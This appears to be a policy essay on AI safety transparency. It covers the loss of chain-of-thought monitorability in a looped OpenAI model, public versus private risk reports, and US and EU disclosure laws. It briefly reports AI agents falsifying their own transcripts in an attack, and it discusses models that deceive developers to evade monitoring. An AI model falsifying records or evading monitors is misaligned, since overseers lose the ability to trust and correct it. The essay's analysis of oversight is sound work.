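On 1 September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that the model used "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. A standard model passes its input through its layers once before producing each word, while a looped model repeats some of the layers. The repetition lets it do more calculation between words and rely less on written reasoning. This makes a small, cheap model more capable, but the extra calculation is not in a language people can read.

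The reaction was immediate. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thought that this, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Kahn reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the next day that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). He was worried about partial disclosure. If rivals believed, even wrongly, that OpenAI had given up readable reasoning and gained a better model, they might do the same. He and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible.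 He also said that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

Depth is the number of calculations a model can do one after another before it has to write something down. Astra could do at most twice as many as GPT-4. A model that writes 1,000 words of reasoning can do 1,000 times as many in sequence, so on this measure Astra would still have to write out any long argument. But depth limits only the number of calculations, and a better-trained model can achieve more with each one. Greenblatt observed that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems without writing out any reasoning.

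Many critics were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Pachocki feared the same race, but he thought misleading reports would start it, while the critics thought OpenAI's own use of the technique would.

The two sides had recently agreed about what companies should disclose. Pachocki and Greenblatt were both among the about 40 people who wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which warned that the opportunity to read models' reasoning might be fragile. According to TNW, the paper asked developers to report monitorability in their system cards and to consider it when deciding whether to release a model.

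In Astra's system card, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and said that the model could complete many more tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI released it anyway. On 6 September, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for a risk assessment. Davies and Bearman see the episode as evidence that disclosure attracts scrutiny, but that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

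There is little sign so far that the leak started a race. In June, before the leak, Anthropic had begun to raise concerns about how well its own models could be monitored. In October, Google described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still legible. Davies and Bearman knew of no leading model confirmed to reason entirely in a hidden form. Still, a new architecture takes time to develop, so any copying might not be visible yet.

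Pachocki had also predicted that monitoring would become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI's November study, which he co-authored, partly supports him, since better text prediction alone made monitoring harder. But the study also found that some architectural changes let models do more without written reasoning, which was the critics' concern.

Clearer disclosure would have countered confused reporting better than silence. On 10 September, Greenblatt and two colleagues proposed that developers publish a figure, verified by outsiders, for the longest calculation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. This would give Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 stronger support and reveal much less to rivals than the design itself would. Pachocki had promised to share more about Astra's architecture, but when Davies and Bearman updated their audit, OpenAI had still not categorically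 confirmed that the model was looped.

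## Why public reports can be less candid than private ones

A developer that expects the public to read its model's reasoning may polish that reasoning, and its employees may polish the safety reports they write. A regulator who relies on those reports then learns less, even if no competitor or criminal reads them. Companies use this argument to ask for confidentiality, so it should be tested in the same way as their claims about gaming and copying.

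### How an expert can gain by ignoring her evidence

The economist Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, studied experts who want to look able. Their overseer may see an expert's decision, its results, or both. Prat found that seeing the results helps the overseer, but seeing the decision can backfire because the expert may ignore her own evidence and do what people expect an able expert to do.

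Suppose a safety analyst must report whether a new AI model is dangerous, and everyone knows that 70% of similar models have been safe. An able analyst's tests are always right, while a mediocre analyst's are right 60% of the time. She is equally likely to be either, and she doesn't know which she is. If she reports what her tests show, she will be right 80% of the time, the average of 100% and 60%.

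Outsiders read her report but cannot find out whether it was correct. They know that an able analyst's tests come back "safe" 70% of the time, because that is how often models are safe. A mediocre analyst's tests come back "safe" only 54% of the time, since (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.54. Outsiders therefore take a report of "safe" as a sign that the analyst is able.

| What she reports, if she follows her tests | How often she reports it | How often it is right | Chance that she is able |
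|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 62% | 90% | 56% |
| "Dangerous" | 38% | 63% | 39% |

An analyst whose tests point to danger will look better if she reports "safe", even though the tests are right in 63% of these cases. If she therefore always reports "safe", she will be right only 70% of the time. Readers will also be unable to tell able analysts from mediocre ones, because both will write the same reports.

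In this example, the temptation disappears if the truth comes out soon. Able analysts are never wrong, so a single mistake would show that an analyst is mediocre. When her tests point to danger, she has a 63% chance of being right if she reports danger and 37% if she doesn't.

Letting an overseer see an expert's decisions as well as their results can make the decisions worse, if ability shows more in one situation than in another. In Prat's example, two situations are equally likely. Able experts always recognise one of them but can only guess in the other, while bad experts guess in both. If the overseer sees only whether a decision was right, experts follow their evidence and are right 62.5% of the time. If she also sees the decision, every expert wants to name the situation that able experts recognise. Naming it makes them look at least as able as naming the other would, whichever situation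 is real, so they all name it and are right only half the time.

Prat therefore suggested keeping some decisions secret until their consequences are visible. Sweden, for example, has one of the world's strongest freedom of information laws, but it gives citizens no right to see information about a public decision until the government has implemented it. Overseers find it hard to keep a promise not to look, however, because in the model they gain most from seeing a decision afterwards in the same cases where they should have promised not to look.

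The model has a single overseer, so it doesn't directly compare public and private reports. A regulator who reads a report in private also forms an opinion of its author, who may be just as tempted to be less candid. Privacy helps if the regulator can check the tests or cares less about appearances than the public does. The theory doesn't justify companies hiding accidents or other results, since disclosing those makes experts more honest.

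### A factory experiment with curtains

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) tested the effect of privacy at a mobile phone factory in southern China, where managers could see across floors the length of football fields. Workers had found faster ways to do their jobs, but they hid these methods from managers and posted lookouts.

Researchers working undercover on the production lines heard a worker say that her team would be much more productive behind curtains. To test this, Bernstein had curtains hung around two randomly chosen lines, each with a day crew and a night crew, and compared these four crews with 28 others over five months. The table shows the average number of fault-free devices each line made per hour.

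| | Before the curtains | After the curtains |
|---|---|---|
| Curtained lines | 216 | 240 |
| Other lines | 219 | 218 |

Output on the curtained lines rose by 11%. Bernstein estimates the effect at about 15 to 25 more devices an hour, depending on the statistical method. Output rose more at night than by day, even though the night shift believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing. This suggests that the workers weren't just working harder because they knew someone was studying them.

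Behind the curtains, workers learned one another's jobs and tried new methods before having to defend them. On one line, they copied down English error messages, had an engineer translate them, and began fixing simple faults without waiting for help. They also spent less time hiding what they did.

Managers could still walk in, and their computers still recorded each line's output. They could no longer watch the workers' methods from outside but could still see the results, which is the arrangement Prat's theory favours. But the workers kept two sets of figures. A whiteboard outside the curtain showed smoothed hourly totals that always met the target, while screens inside showed the real ones.

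The experiment covered two lines in one factory. Its main limitation as evidence about AI is that phones are easy to count, while nobody can count the dangers a safety team has missed. If a company shielded its safety team from observation, the privacy could hide failures as well as useful experiments.

### Meetings that turned out to be on record

The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee offers evidence about what people say when they expect their words to be published. For years, staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members believed that no word-for-word record survived. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, they learned that the Fed had kept transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

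In 2018, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Prat published a study of the change. They used software to identify the topics that members discussed between 1987 and 2006, when Alan Greenspan was chair. They compared how newer members and veterans changed after 1993, because newer members have more of a reputation to build and so publication should affect them more.

In the discussion of the economy, which members can prepare for, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures. The prospect of publication seems to have made them work harder (the discipline effect). In the debate about where to set interest rates, they asked fewer questions, covered fewer topics and spoke more like Greenspan (the conformity effect). In 2008, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage had also found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals.

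Hansen, McMahon and Prat then measured influence by how far later speakers took up the topics a member had raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, so the researchers concluded that the discipline effect was stronger. Influence is an indirect measure, and the study doesn't show whether the Fed set interest rates any better. But it is evidence against a simple choice between candour and publication, because publication improved the parts of the meeting that depended on preparation while damaging argument. A safety report needs both preparation and argument. Staff may test a model more thoroughly if outsiders will see the results, but still hesitate to write that they disagree with their chief executive.

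### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation provides the best-known case for confidentiality. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

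The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a system for pilots to report near misses, but pilots did not trust it because the FAA could also punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes identifying details, warns whoever can fix the problem and puts many of the reports in a public database. The FAA usually waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than 2 million reports.

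That total does not show how many reports NASA would have received without confidentiality. Denmark's experience gives a better idea of its effect. Danish air traffic controllers feared both punishment and newspaper stories based on freedom of information requests. In 2001 a new law made their reports confidential and exempt from those requests, and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so confidentiality may account for only part of the increase.

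These systems disclose mistakes but hide who made them. Hiding the source would be harder in AI, because a report on a leading model could come from only a handful of companies, and the technical details would often show which one. Pilots also share an interest in learning about a dangerous airport, whereas an AI company may gain customers when a rival's model fails. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a 2025 study in which self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data for competitive reasons.

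### Two versions of Anthropic's risk report

Readers can rarely compare what an AI company writes for the public with what it writes in private. In August 2026, Anthropic produced public and private versions of a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR read both versions, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes from each.

The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

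A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Readers of the public version would have concluded that the company was at less than a factor of two, when the private version showed that it wasn't sure.

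METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

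The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not a lie, but it left out the uncertainty. Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for the omission, because a rival could not copy anything from the words "roughly two". The company may have wanted to avoid alarming people or appearing to have crossed its own threshold, or the author may have shortened a complicated passage. One pair of sentences is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

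Other parts of the public version were more candid. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, found in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this one revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. He reached this favourable conclusion by assuming that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which few readers can check because they see only the public version.

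METR tries to help readers by attaching a statement about redactions to its public reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. A company could let an outsider attach a similar statement to the company's report, covering reworded as well as deleted passages.

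### How legal liability affects what companies write

A company's lawyers have reason to prefer vague language. People who sue an American company for negligence must usually show that it failed to take reasonable care, and a report that plainly describes a danger can help them by proving that the company knew about it.

Juries may also punish a company for having analyzed a risk. In work published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave several hundred people eligible for jury service descriptions of accidents and asked them to set damages. They tended to award more when the company had compared the cost of a safety measure with the lives it would save than when it had done no such analysis. If real juries behave the same way, a company can reduce its legal risk by not doing the analysis or not writing it down.

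Confidential documents carry some of the same risk. A court can order a company to hand them over, although someone must first know enough to sue. In most of the United States, a company that shows its lawyers' advice to a regulator loses the right to keep that advice from people who sue it. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members are AI developers, has asked for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share information about risks. Its members would benefit from weaker liability even if they shared nothing useful.

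Liability can also make public documents more candid. When a company sells shares, investors can sue it for leaving out important facts as well as for false statements, so its lawyers have a reason to insist on disclosure. Cotra reported that in early November 2026, Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale stated that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The filing was more forthcoming than the August report, although both were public. Faster progress since August and METR's published criticism may explain some of the difference.

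### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

A company that must publish every serious flaw it finds may decide to look less hard, since it cannot disclose flaws it has not found.

Suppose a safety test costs a developer $2 million and has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw. Finding the flaw early would save the developer $30 million in later repairs and compensation. If the developer doesn't have to disclose the flaw, the test is worth an average of (0.2 × 30) − 2 = $4 million. If it does, and publishing the flaw would cost it $40 million in lost sales and lawsuits, testing loses it an average of $4 million, because 0.2 × (30 − 40) − 2 = −4.

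| The developer's duty | Cost of disclosing a flaw | Average gain from testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $4 million | Yes |
| Tell the regulator in confidence | $10 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Publish the flaw | $40 million | −$4 million | No |
| Publish the flaw, with a $10 million fine for not testing | $40 million | −$4 million | Yes, to avoid the fine |

In the third row, a rule meant to inform the public leaves everyone, including the developer, knowing less. In the second row, confidentiality solves this problem, but customers may keep using a flawed model without knowing it. In the last row, the law requires both the test and the disclosure, so the public learns of the flaw. This works only if the regulator can tell a thorough test from a token one, because a developer that has to test but hopes to find nothing will choose an easy test.

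In 2012, the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found that compulsory disclosure makes better use of what companies already know about their products, but that companies find out more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results. Voluntary disclosure can therefore be better for society overall. The difference disappears if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careless, because ignorance would then save them no money.

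Developers also have less reason to avoid testing a model when outsiders can test it themselves. If thousands of researchers have access to the model, somebody will probably find the flaw, and the developer will look worse for having missed it. A developer that uses a model only internally doesn't face this pressure. The argument against a duty to publish is therefore strongest for the systems outsiders know least about, which are also the systems where a duty to test would add the most.

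The limited evidence from AI companies suggests that public reports can be candid. OpenAI searched for accidental grading of its models' reasoning and published what it found. It also published Astra's poor monitorability. But OpenAI made these disclosures voluntarily, and a company that is free to stay silent doesn't face the incentive in the third row of the table.

### Frank reports can still be wrong

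Defenders of publication reply that a private report may be candid but wrong, and that its few readers may share the author's assumptions. Insiders can also see a danger and fail to act on it, as insiders at OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack.

METR's reviews show the value of outside scrutiny. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that argued its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Some of it came from an internal survey of 16 staff, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get reliable answers from such surveys. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. By August, Anthropic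 was estimating that speed-up.

These corrections came from an outsider who could see non-public material, so they are better evidence for outside scrutiny than for publication. The same is true of the revisions to a sabotage risk report Anthropic wrote in 2025. METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts and asked for more evidence, which led to several revisions of both the report and METR's review.

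Publication let people without such access join in. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted version of METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's research. She concluded from the published version and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold. Four days later, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, used the same version to argue that Congress should demand the redacted parts.

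Outside reviewers may also soften what they write when a company controls publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But they knew about the veto while writing, so the lack of redactions doesn't show whether they held anything back.

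Some material never reaches outsiders. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that current and former employees of leading AI companies have described safety research that remains unpublished, in some cases because of public relations concerns. The evidence is anecdotal, and there may be more innocent reasons, such as lack of time or fear of spreading dangerous information. Whatever the reason, outside researchers have to guess what the companies already know.

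The secrecy that encourages candour can also hide wrongdoing. Prat cites the US Supreme Court's 1974 ruling on President Nixon's tapes, in which the Court accepted that people who expect publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". The Court nevertheless ordered Nixon to give the tapes to a judge, who would examine them in private and pass on what was relevant to a criminal trial. Prosecutors needed the recordings because Nixon's advisers had spoken frankly, expecting secrecy. One tape showed that Nixon had tried to obstruct the investigation of the Watergate burglary, and he resigned about two weeks after the ruling.

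## What the law shows to regulators and what to the public

Laws on advanced AI give officials some information in confidence and give the public less of it, as the Supreme Court's order on Nixon's tapes did. This approach is called tiered disclosure.

The easiest way to compare the laws is to follow one test result through each of them. Suppose a developer with several billion dollars in revenue tests whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The test has 100 tasks, and the model completes 46. The company's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards at 50. Any careful reader would want to know that the score was so close to the limit, and how hard the company had tried to get the model to score higher.

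### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, was the first US state law of its kind. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they set danger thresholds, test whether models reach them, and respond when they do. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example because the model gave expert help with a weapon.

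The developer must therefore publish something about its biological test, but it doesn't have to give the score. It could report 46 out of 100, or write only that the model "remained below our threshold". Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the statement about the threshold is true, and statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Anthropic's public statement that AI was speeding up its research "not yet by a factor of 2" was also accurate without giving an exact figure.

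The developer also decides what to redact, and may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Nobody has to check the redactions when the developer publishes the document, and the state does not automatically receive the original. The attorney general could seek the original in an investigation, which is presumably why developers have to keep it.

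A developer may rarely need to redact a test result. The law requires only a summary, so the developer can leave the score out without explaining why, because it has to explain only what it redacts.

For a model on sale, SB 53 gives state officials the same document as the public. Developers with lower revenue have to publish less, even if their models are equally powerful. They must list details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not the results of any danger tests.

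Outsiders have already used the published documents to check a company against its own promises. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute was possible because the framework and the system card were public. It also showed a weakness of letting a company write the rules it must follow, which is that the company can write them vaguely.

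*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, examined SB 53 a year after it passed. Under the law, as the study describes it, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. So far the law provides less for verification than for trust. Singer and his colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also see important early choices to make, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The state will not begin publishing annual summaries of incidents until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well it uses the information it receives in confidence.

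### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks and release reports that New York requires as identical to California's. But the wording differs slightly: California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each risk, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. A New York official would therefore have a slightly better argument that "below our threshold" is not a sufficient description. New York's redaction rules are the same as California's.

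New York originally planned to give its officials more information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the version signed in December 2025 required developers to make unredacted safety policies available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and to hire an independent auditor every year. The final version dropped both requirements. California also dropped an audit requirement. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that required annual outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law requires none.

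The final RAISE Act sets up a new office in New York's financial regulator to enforce the law. The office can write rules, so it may be able to require more informative reports without new legislation. Large developers must pay its running costs.

Illinois has kept the audit requirement in its law, SB 315. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the governor signed the bill on 7 July 2026, most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and audits start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law otherwise follows the pattern set by California and New York.

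The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The auditor checks compliance with the disclosure rules, including the limits on redaction, so it could object if the company had blacked out the score of 46 merely to avoid embarrassment. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may redact the audit report before publishing it. The state receives the redacted copy, so a private firm sees more than the regulator does. Officials would learn of an unjustified redaction only if the auditor described it in a passage that the developer left in.

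### The European Union

The EU gives the regulator much more. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The duties began in August 2025, though providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

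A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report. It can delay the full report by up to 15 working days if it sends an interim version. The report must include the results of the safety tests, how the company ran them and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's answers from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more.

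The AI Office would therefore learn of the 46 and could read some of the answers it was based on. If the model had refused to attempt half of the tasks, for example, an official might suspect it was capable of more. The company can redact the report it sends to the AI Office only if a national security law requires it to.

The public is less certain to learn anything. Under the code, signatories publish a summary of a Model Report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. California's rule is firmer because it always requires large developers to publish some summary of their results.

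Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Members of the public can request documents from the Commission, but it may refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

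The AI Act also requires a public summary of training data. Under the Commission's template, most providers list the top 10% of the web domains they collected from, ranked by amount of content. It is odd that the public has a firmer right to know which websites a model learned from than whether it can help someone make a biological weapon.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
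| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| What the public learns about the test | A summary of the result | A summary of the result | A summary of the result | Sometimes a summary |
| What officials receive as well | Nothing | Nothing, unless new rules require it | Nothing | Full results and sample answers |
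| Who checks redactions | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | An auditor hired by the developer | Officials, who have the full report |

### Tests of models that stay inside the company

If the developer never releases the model and uses it only for its own research, different disclosure rules apply to the 46. Under all three state laws, the developer sends officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summary is confidential and exempt from public records requests. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York's office has to agree to any change.

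The EU's position is less clear, because the code's reports cover models that a company puts on the market. Charnock and colleagues note that the reports must describe how such a model has been used, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". But a model that a company never puts on the market may need no report.

A bad test result also doesn't count as a "critical safety incident", which developers must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, because agents falsified some of their own transcripts, but a lawyer could contest nearly every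 element.

Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about internal use. They propose a list that covers what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. They would split each item into a public summary and confidential details, as they also advise for computing figures.

A company could publish that it uses an internal model to write training data, but disclose only in confidence where in the process it does so. It could tell regulators immediately which family a new model belongs to, and the public after a short delay. It would report scores on tests of AI research ability after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Such figures need not reveal how a model works. Anthropic has published an estimate that one of its models made staff four times as productive on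 average.

Charnock and colleagues also consider a less respectable reason for secrecy, that internal practices may look bad. If a company's models work for days without supervision, a general summary may spare it bad publicity, but the details may still alarm regulators. Charnock and colleagues reply that a company is better off hearing about a dangerous practice before it causes an accident. That is true in the long run, but a manager facing a deadline may not see it that way. A voluntary scheme would therefore probably miss the worst practices.

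In October 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models and giving the federal government a closer view of the process (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### Sharing confidential reports between states

A confidential report may reach an official who can do little with it. If a company sends its summary to one state, officials in other states may not know there is anything to ask about. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. He argues that the most serious risks may appear before a model reaches the public, and notes that most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were instances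 of an unreleased research model.

New York's law seems well suited to sharing reports with other government bodies. Its office may send them both incident reports and summaries of internal risks at its discretion. California's law lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention the summaries of internal risks. New York would still have to choose its recipients carefully. It can exempt a report only from its own freedom of information law, so a report sent to a state with stronger public-records rules might become public there.

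### The unpublished federal framework

No general federal law in the US would require the company to tell anyone about the 46. A company may have to report a serious cyberattack to investors and notify customers of a data breach. But it may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in testing if nobody has been harmed, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained for Reuters in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*.

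The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release, but it has kept the text secret. The framework follows President Trump's June 2026 executive order. The administration finished the framework by 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies. It mostly left out smaller companies and developers of open-source AI, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, as first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

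The non-profit Protect Democracy had already requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and it sued four federal departments and offices on 1 September. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the first response was 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. The group then narrowed its request to the framework itself, its list of "trusted partners", the terms for companies joining a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, and the legal authority for both schemes.

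On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement struck in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index the government had to provide, which describes each record without revealing its contents.

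| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, privilege |
| A draft executive order from May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could use a model before release | 46 | National security, the cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality |

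Privilege here covers the president's communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by early November. The index listed nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer is expected to report a score of 46, or what score would worry the government. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists other unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner calls the scheme a "de facto" licensing system. The messages in the index support part of that description, because they show officials clearing particular partners for early access.

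### Whether the rules themselves should be secret

The government might withhold some of this for understandable reasons. A foreign spy agency with a list of companies that have early access to a model that can write cyberattacks would know where to look for the model. The government also says it compiled the names from confidential customer lists. Details of how it tests models could help a developer train its models for the tests or help an enemy learn what American officials fear most.

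These reasons apply much better to names and test questions than to the standard a model must meet. A seven-page document could contain a standard, but hardly a full set of tests. If a few sentences would help an attacker, the government could black them out and publish the rest, but it says it cannot separate any part for release.

The risk of gaming is an especially weak argument for keeping the framework secret, because the White House has already shown it to some of the large developers, which are the best placed to game a review. Small developers that want to comply have not seen it, and neither have academics who might notice a badly designed rule. The secrecy could still help mainly against foreign governments.

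Secrecy about the legal basis is even harder to defend, because disclosing a legal argument would not help anyone build a weapon. The government could publish a separate statement of the authority it relies on and keep the draft order private, since officials need to discuss drafts and legal advice frankly. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the privilege for internal deliberation does not cover final opinions explaining a decision an agency has already made, partly because Congress had wanted to prevent "secret law". That principle may not help Protect Democracy with a framework the government calls voluntary, and it does not override the national security exemption.

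Protect Democracy's main objection is that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that this secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and that openness could also prevent honest mistakes.

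California, New York and the EU keep companies' test results confidential but publish the rules on what developers must report, so anyone can read the rules and object that they require too much or too little. In the federal case, both the results and the rules are hidden, so critics cannot tell whether the government is following its own procedure.

### Objections to showing regulators more than the public

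Some critics of tiered disclosure doubt that regulators can use what they receive. California's confidential summaries go to its Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for dealing with earthquakes and wildfires, and New York's go to a regulator of banks and insurers. A specialist reading a published report may spot a mistake that these officials would miss.

Governments can hire specialists, however. One of the Carnegie study's writers now works for California's emergency office, and New York can charge developers for the staff it needs. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the US non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards. But those testers work for specialist national institutes and had access to working systems, so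 a state official with a short written summary is in a much weaker position to find faults.

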